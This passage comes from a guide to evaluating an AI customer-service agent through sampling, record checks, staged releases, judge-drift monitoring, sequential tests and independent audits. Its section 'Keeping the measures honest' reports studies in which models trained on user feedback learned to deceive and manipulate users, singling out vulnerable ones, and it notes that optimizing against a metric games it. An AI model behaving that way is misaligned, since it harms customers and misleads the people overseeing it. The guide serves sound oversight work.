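Complaints can reveal a new fault, and the random sample can show how common it is. Suppose three customers complain that the agent promised free returns on sale items, which the retailer doesn't offer. A search of the 1,000 sampled conversations finds the same promise in five, which suggests about 350 cases a month. With only five examples, the true number could be from about 110 to 820, but it is clearly more than the three that led to complaints. The retailer can then write a mystery-shopping script about returning sale items and rerun it after every change to the agent.

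### What a small firm should do first

A small firm can't shrink the random sample in proportion to its size. With 2,000 contained conversations a month, it would still have to check about 670 of them for a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points.

A firm should begin with record checks, because each mismatch identifies a customer it can still help. It should also read every complaint and check 100 random conversations a month, which would take about 15 hours at the retailer's rates. The margin of error would be about 9 points, which is small enough to distinguish a resolution rate of 71% from the 90% a supplier might advertise, but not from 75%.

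The next step is to write about 40 mystery-shopping scripts that the shop can rerun whenever the agent changes. Randomised comparisons can wait, because splitting a month's 2,000 conversations evenly between two versions of the agent would let the shop reliably detect only differences of nearly 6 points or more.

### When measures disagree

A firm should not average conflicting measures into one score, because the conflict is often a clue to what went wrong. The table gives three examples.

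| Pattern | Possible causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| High ratings, but failed record checks | Customers gave their ratings before the refund was due, or the records are incomplete | Phone 50 customers whose refunds seem to be missing |
| Low ratings, but solved problems | Customers disliked the policy, the effort or the agent's manner, or the firm's definition of "solved" is too loose | Read 100 of these conversations and sort them by cause |
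| Falling complaints, but rising departures | Complaining became harder, or customers left because of prices or a competitor | Compare departures among customers who did and didn't contact the service |

In the first case, if 48 of the 50 customers have their money, the retailer should repair its records. If only a few do, it should pay the rest and find out why the agent's requests fail.

The right response to low ratings depends on what the reviewers find. If most of the 100 customers objected to a 60-day limit that the agent explained correctly, a friendlier agent won't help much. If they had to repeat their order number three times, the retailer can fix that and test the new version on a random half of its customers.

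If departures rise equally among customers who contacted the service and those who didn't, a price increase is a more likely cause than the agent. If they rise mainly among customers who contacted it, the retailer should phone a random sample of those who left and ask whether they tried to complain. Mystery shoppers can also try to complain and record how many steps it takes.

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly puzzling result from a live test at Nubank. A new language model raised the card agent's self-service rate by 8.8 percentage points without a detectable change in tNPS. The new model may have solved more problems while pleasing customers as much as before, but more customers may also have accepted a poor answer without asking for an employee.

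Results from before the live test give a reason to check for poor answers. In simulated conversations, the new model failed 35.2% of checks on how it retrieved information, compared with 2.4% for the old one. The bank then reduced these failures by revising the instructions, but the researchers don't report the final rate. Checking a sample of live answers from both models against delivery records would help show whether the new model gave customers worse answers.

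### Releasing a new version

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three ways to try a new version of an agent on live traffic. In shadow mode, the new version runs alongside the old one, but customers see only the old one's replies. In a canary release, the firm gives the new version a small share of customers and gradually increases it. In an A/B test, the firm splits customers between the versions and compares results. Shadow mode is the safest for customers, but it can't show how they would react to the new replies.

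Nubank first tests new versions of its agent in simulated conversations. Alcobaça and colleagues replace the bank's real systems with invented responses in these simulations, so the simulations can't test whether a card reissue works. Record checks are therefore especially important in the first days after a release. According to Gupta and colleagues, the bank starts each version with 1% to 5% of traffic and treats a new language model like any other change to the agent. When the bank switched from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up customers' data before replying unless its instructions explicitly required it. The bank fixed this by adding one instruction.

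A small release can catch large faults but not small declines. At 5% of traffic, the retailer's new version would get about 1,150 conversations in its first week, enough to reliably detect only a drop of about 4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 71.4% to 69.4%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the retailer needs this many conversations with each version:

***n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.714 × 0.286 + 0.694 × 0.306) / 0.02² ≈ 8,200**

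The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real change. This calculation uses the success rate for contained conversations, but the retailer should compare everyone it assigned to each version, including escalated customers. That raises the required sample size slightly, to about 8,500.

The formula also assumes a correct verdict on every conversation. Reading 16,400 conversations would take people 1,640 hours, so the retailer will probably use the AI judge. But a 2-point rise in the failure rate raises the share of conversations the judge flags by only 1.4 points, from 30% to 31.4%, and detecting that smaller rise takes about 17,000 conversations with each version. People also need to label a sample from both versions, in case the judge makes different mistakes on each.

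After the release, the retailer could keep a random 5% of customers on the old version for another month. It could then compare the two groups on outcomes that take longer to appear, such as whether refunds arrive and how many customers leave.

### Checking again after every update

Good tests can miss the harm done by a small change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company told its programming assistant in April 2026 to keep its messages short. Weeks of internal tests had found no harm. Users then reported declining quality, partly because of two other changes, and a broader set of tests found that the new instruction had lowered one score by 3%. Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days. It now runs a broad set of tests for every change to these instructions.

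A fault that affects few users is even harder to detect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault in August 2025 that initially affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. The company's evaluations and small early releases missed it, and the first user reports looked like normal variation. A later change to how the company distributed requests raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. At the retailer, a fault affecting 0.8% of conversations would appear in about nine of a new version's first 1,150. The average would hardly change, but someone reading complaints might notice that several described the same problem.

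The retailer should therefore rerun its scripts after every update to the model, the agent's instructions or company policy, and once a month even if nothing seems to have changed. After a policy change, it also has to update the correct answers in the scripts. If it extends its returns period from 60 to 90 days, a script that still lists refusal as the correct answer to a return on day 75 will mark the agent wrong for accepting it.

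The AI judge can also change, because its supplier may update the underlying model without notice. The agent's scores will then move even if the service hasn't changed. Li proposes setting aside a fixed set of human-labelled examples and having the judge rescore them regularly. Since the examples stay the same, a shift in their scores must come from the judge.

Li tested this on written replies and summaries, not on customer service. With 200 examples, the method detected one real model update in all 60 simulated runs on the replies and in 50 of 60 on the summaries. But it needs enough examples and frequent checks. On the replies, with only 50 examples and less frequent checks, it wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed. Li also found that monitoring the average over all topics never detected a mild decline in a single topic, but monitoring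 each topic separately could.

### Watching results without false alarms

Managers like to look at results every day, but ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single look. If the retailer checks two identical versions once, it has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that they differ, but that chance rises if it checks every day and stops at the first significant result. In Li's data, repeating a standard test after every new score produced a false alarm in 75% of the runs on written replies where nothing had changed.

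*Always valid* methods solve this problem. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) introduced them to A/B testing so that firms could act on results as they arrived. Adobe uses one such method, called a confidence sequence, in its testing software. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true difference, however often the firm checks the results. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true difference only at a single planned check.

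The intervals have to be wider to achieve this. Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) give a formula for the width in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*. An ordinary interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, while theirs extends about 3.04 at its narrowest. Matching the ordinary interval's width therefore requires (3.04 / 1.96)², or about 2.4, times as much data. This fits the researchers' estimate that a test needs two to three times the usual sample, which would raise the retailer's 8,200 conversations with each version to about 16,000 to 25,000.

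The researchers also compared the methods on 2,089 real tests. Under the ordinary test with repeated checks, 901 looked significant, but 308 of those did not under the stricter method. Some of the 308 differences may have been real but too small to confirm with the available data, but a firm that trusted the ordinary test could still have made many changes that had no effect.

The retailer can avoid needing extra data by fixing the sample size in advance and analysing the result once. It would still need an always-valid method for its daily safety checks, since it should stop a harmful version as soon as the evidence is strong enough. One confirmed case of a severe failure, such as giving a customer's address to a stranger, is enough reason to stop.

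### Keeping the measures honest

A measure becomes less reliable when the agent's developers or supplier optimize the agent for it directly. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn good feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else. A firm that checked only average ratings could easily miss this.

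*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) traces a similar problem to a goal that rewards changing people's beliefs without specifying how. Paying a supplier for every customer who stops asking questions has the same weakness. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, explains that developers can also exploit a measure's mistakes without training a model, by choosing among the model's outputs or revising its instructions.

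The retailer should therefore keep some measures out of the agent's training and the supplier's contract. For example, it could pay for resolutions that customers confirm and use the random sample only as a check. If paid resolutions rose but the share of correct answers in the sample didn't, the retailer would have reason to doubt the payment measure. Developers who can't see the mystery-shopping scripts will still need examples of failures to fix, so the retailer can show them some of the sampled conversations and replace those with new ones the next month.

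Before anyone sees the results, the retailer should write down what counts as solved, how long it will wait for repeat contacts, which channels it includes and what drop would make it withdraw a new version. Otherwise, a manager could choose between a true resolution rate of 71% and the 97.8% that comes from counting only chats in which the customer didn't return within a day.

The people who measure quality should not depend on those who benefit from a good result. The best evidence for this comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent inspectors re-checked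 some of the readings on unannounced visits, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was below the legal limit. The reforms cut these false reports by 80%, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The researchers introduced the reforms together, so they can't say which mattered most. Customer service is also very different from pollution control, but a supplier that scores its own agent has a similar conflict of interest.

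At the retailer, the reviewers could report to the finance department instead of the customer service manager, and nobody's bonus should depend on their verdicts. The second review of 200 conversations works like the unannounced visits in Gujarat. Once a year, an outside auditor could repeat the checks on its own random sample, drawn from the complete list of conversations so that the firm can't leave out its worst ones. The supplier's contract should give the auditor access to this list and to the agent's record of its actions.

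### The cost to the firm and its customers

A manager could object that the reviewers would do more good by spending the 290 hours serving customers. At ten minutes each, they could handle 1,740 more conversations a month. About 2,500 customers could then go straight to an employee, since employees would have served 30% of them anyway. Employees' resolution rate is 10 percentage points higher, so about 250 more customers would get a solution. The review programme would do more good only if its findings raised the agent's resolution rate by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

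Record checks easily meet that standard, because they take 10 hours and could help 3,000 customers get their refunds. Whether the other measures are worth the time depends on whether the retailer fixes the problems it finds. Halving the margin of error on the random sample, from 2.8 to 1.4 points, would take 4,000 conversations and 600 hours a month, which is hard to justify unless a decision depends on the extra precision.

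Calls and surveys also use up customers' patience. The calls reach fewer than 1% of the 70,000 customers, but the satisfaction survey goes to all of them. If the retailer sent it to a random quarter of them, it would get about 1,830 answers instead of 7,320, and the margin of error would grow from 0.8 to 1.6 points. That increase is small compared with the nonresponse bias, which already makes the satisfaction score about 10 points too high.

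Privacy sets a firmer limit. Support conversations can contain addresses, payment details and news of an illness or death. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a report on AI agents by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, covers two relevant principles. Purpose limitation means that firms can use personal data only for the reasons they have given people, or for compatible ones. Data minimisation means that they can use no more of it than they need. Reviewing a sample of 1,000 conversations is easier to justify under these principles than having an AI judge read them all.

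Some US customers have sued over AI analysis of their calls. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that one court, in line with two others, let an eavesdropping claim proceed over an outside company's undisclosed analysis. Another court dismissed a claim under the federal wiretapping law. Squire Patton Boggs' *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025) describes a case about Domino's AI phone assistant, in which the court treated the assistant's supplier as a third party to the call. The California law at issue sets damages of at least $5,000 per violation, without proof of harm. The rulings in customers' favour let their cases continue without deciding who was right.

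A court dismissed a similar claim against Google about calls to the phone company Verizon. According to FBT Gibbons' *ChatBot or Not*, the court relied on an exemption for telephone companies and their agents, which probably wouldn't protect an ordinary retailer. A firm that uses an outside AI judge should tell customers so before the conversation starts and get legal advice on whether it also needs their consent.

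Nubank's safeguards are a useful model. Gupta and colleagues remove or mask names and sensitive financial details before they use conversations for evaluation. Access depends on a person's role and expires after a set time, and the bank audits that access. Contracts forbid outside model suppliers from training on the data. The retailer would have to check payment records before masking, because a reviewer can't trace a refund without the order number. It could then keep the verdicts and delete most of the conversations, apart from a small masked set for testing the AI judge.

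These protections can make faults harder to find. In its account of the 2025 faults, Anthropic says its privacy controls kept engineers from examining conversations that users had not reported, which made the problems harder to reproduce. The retailer could help by adding a button that lets customers send a conversation for review. But customers who believe a wrong answer have no reason to press it, so the retailer would still need permission to read a random sample.
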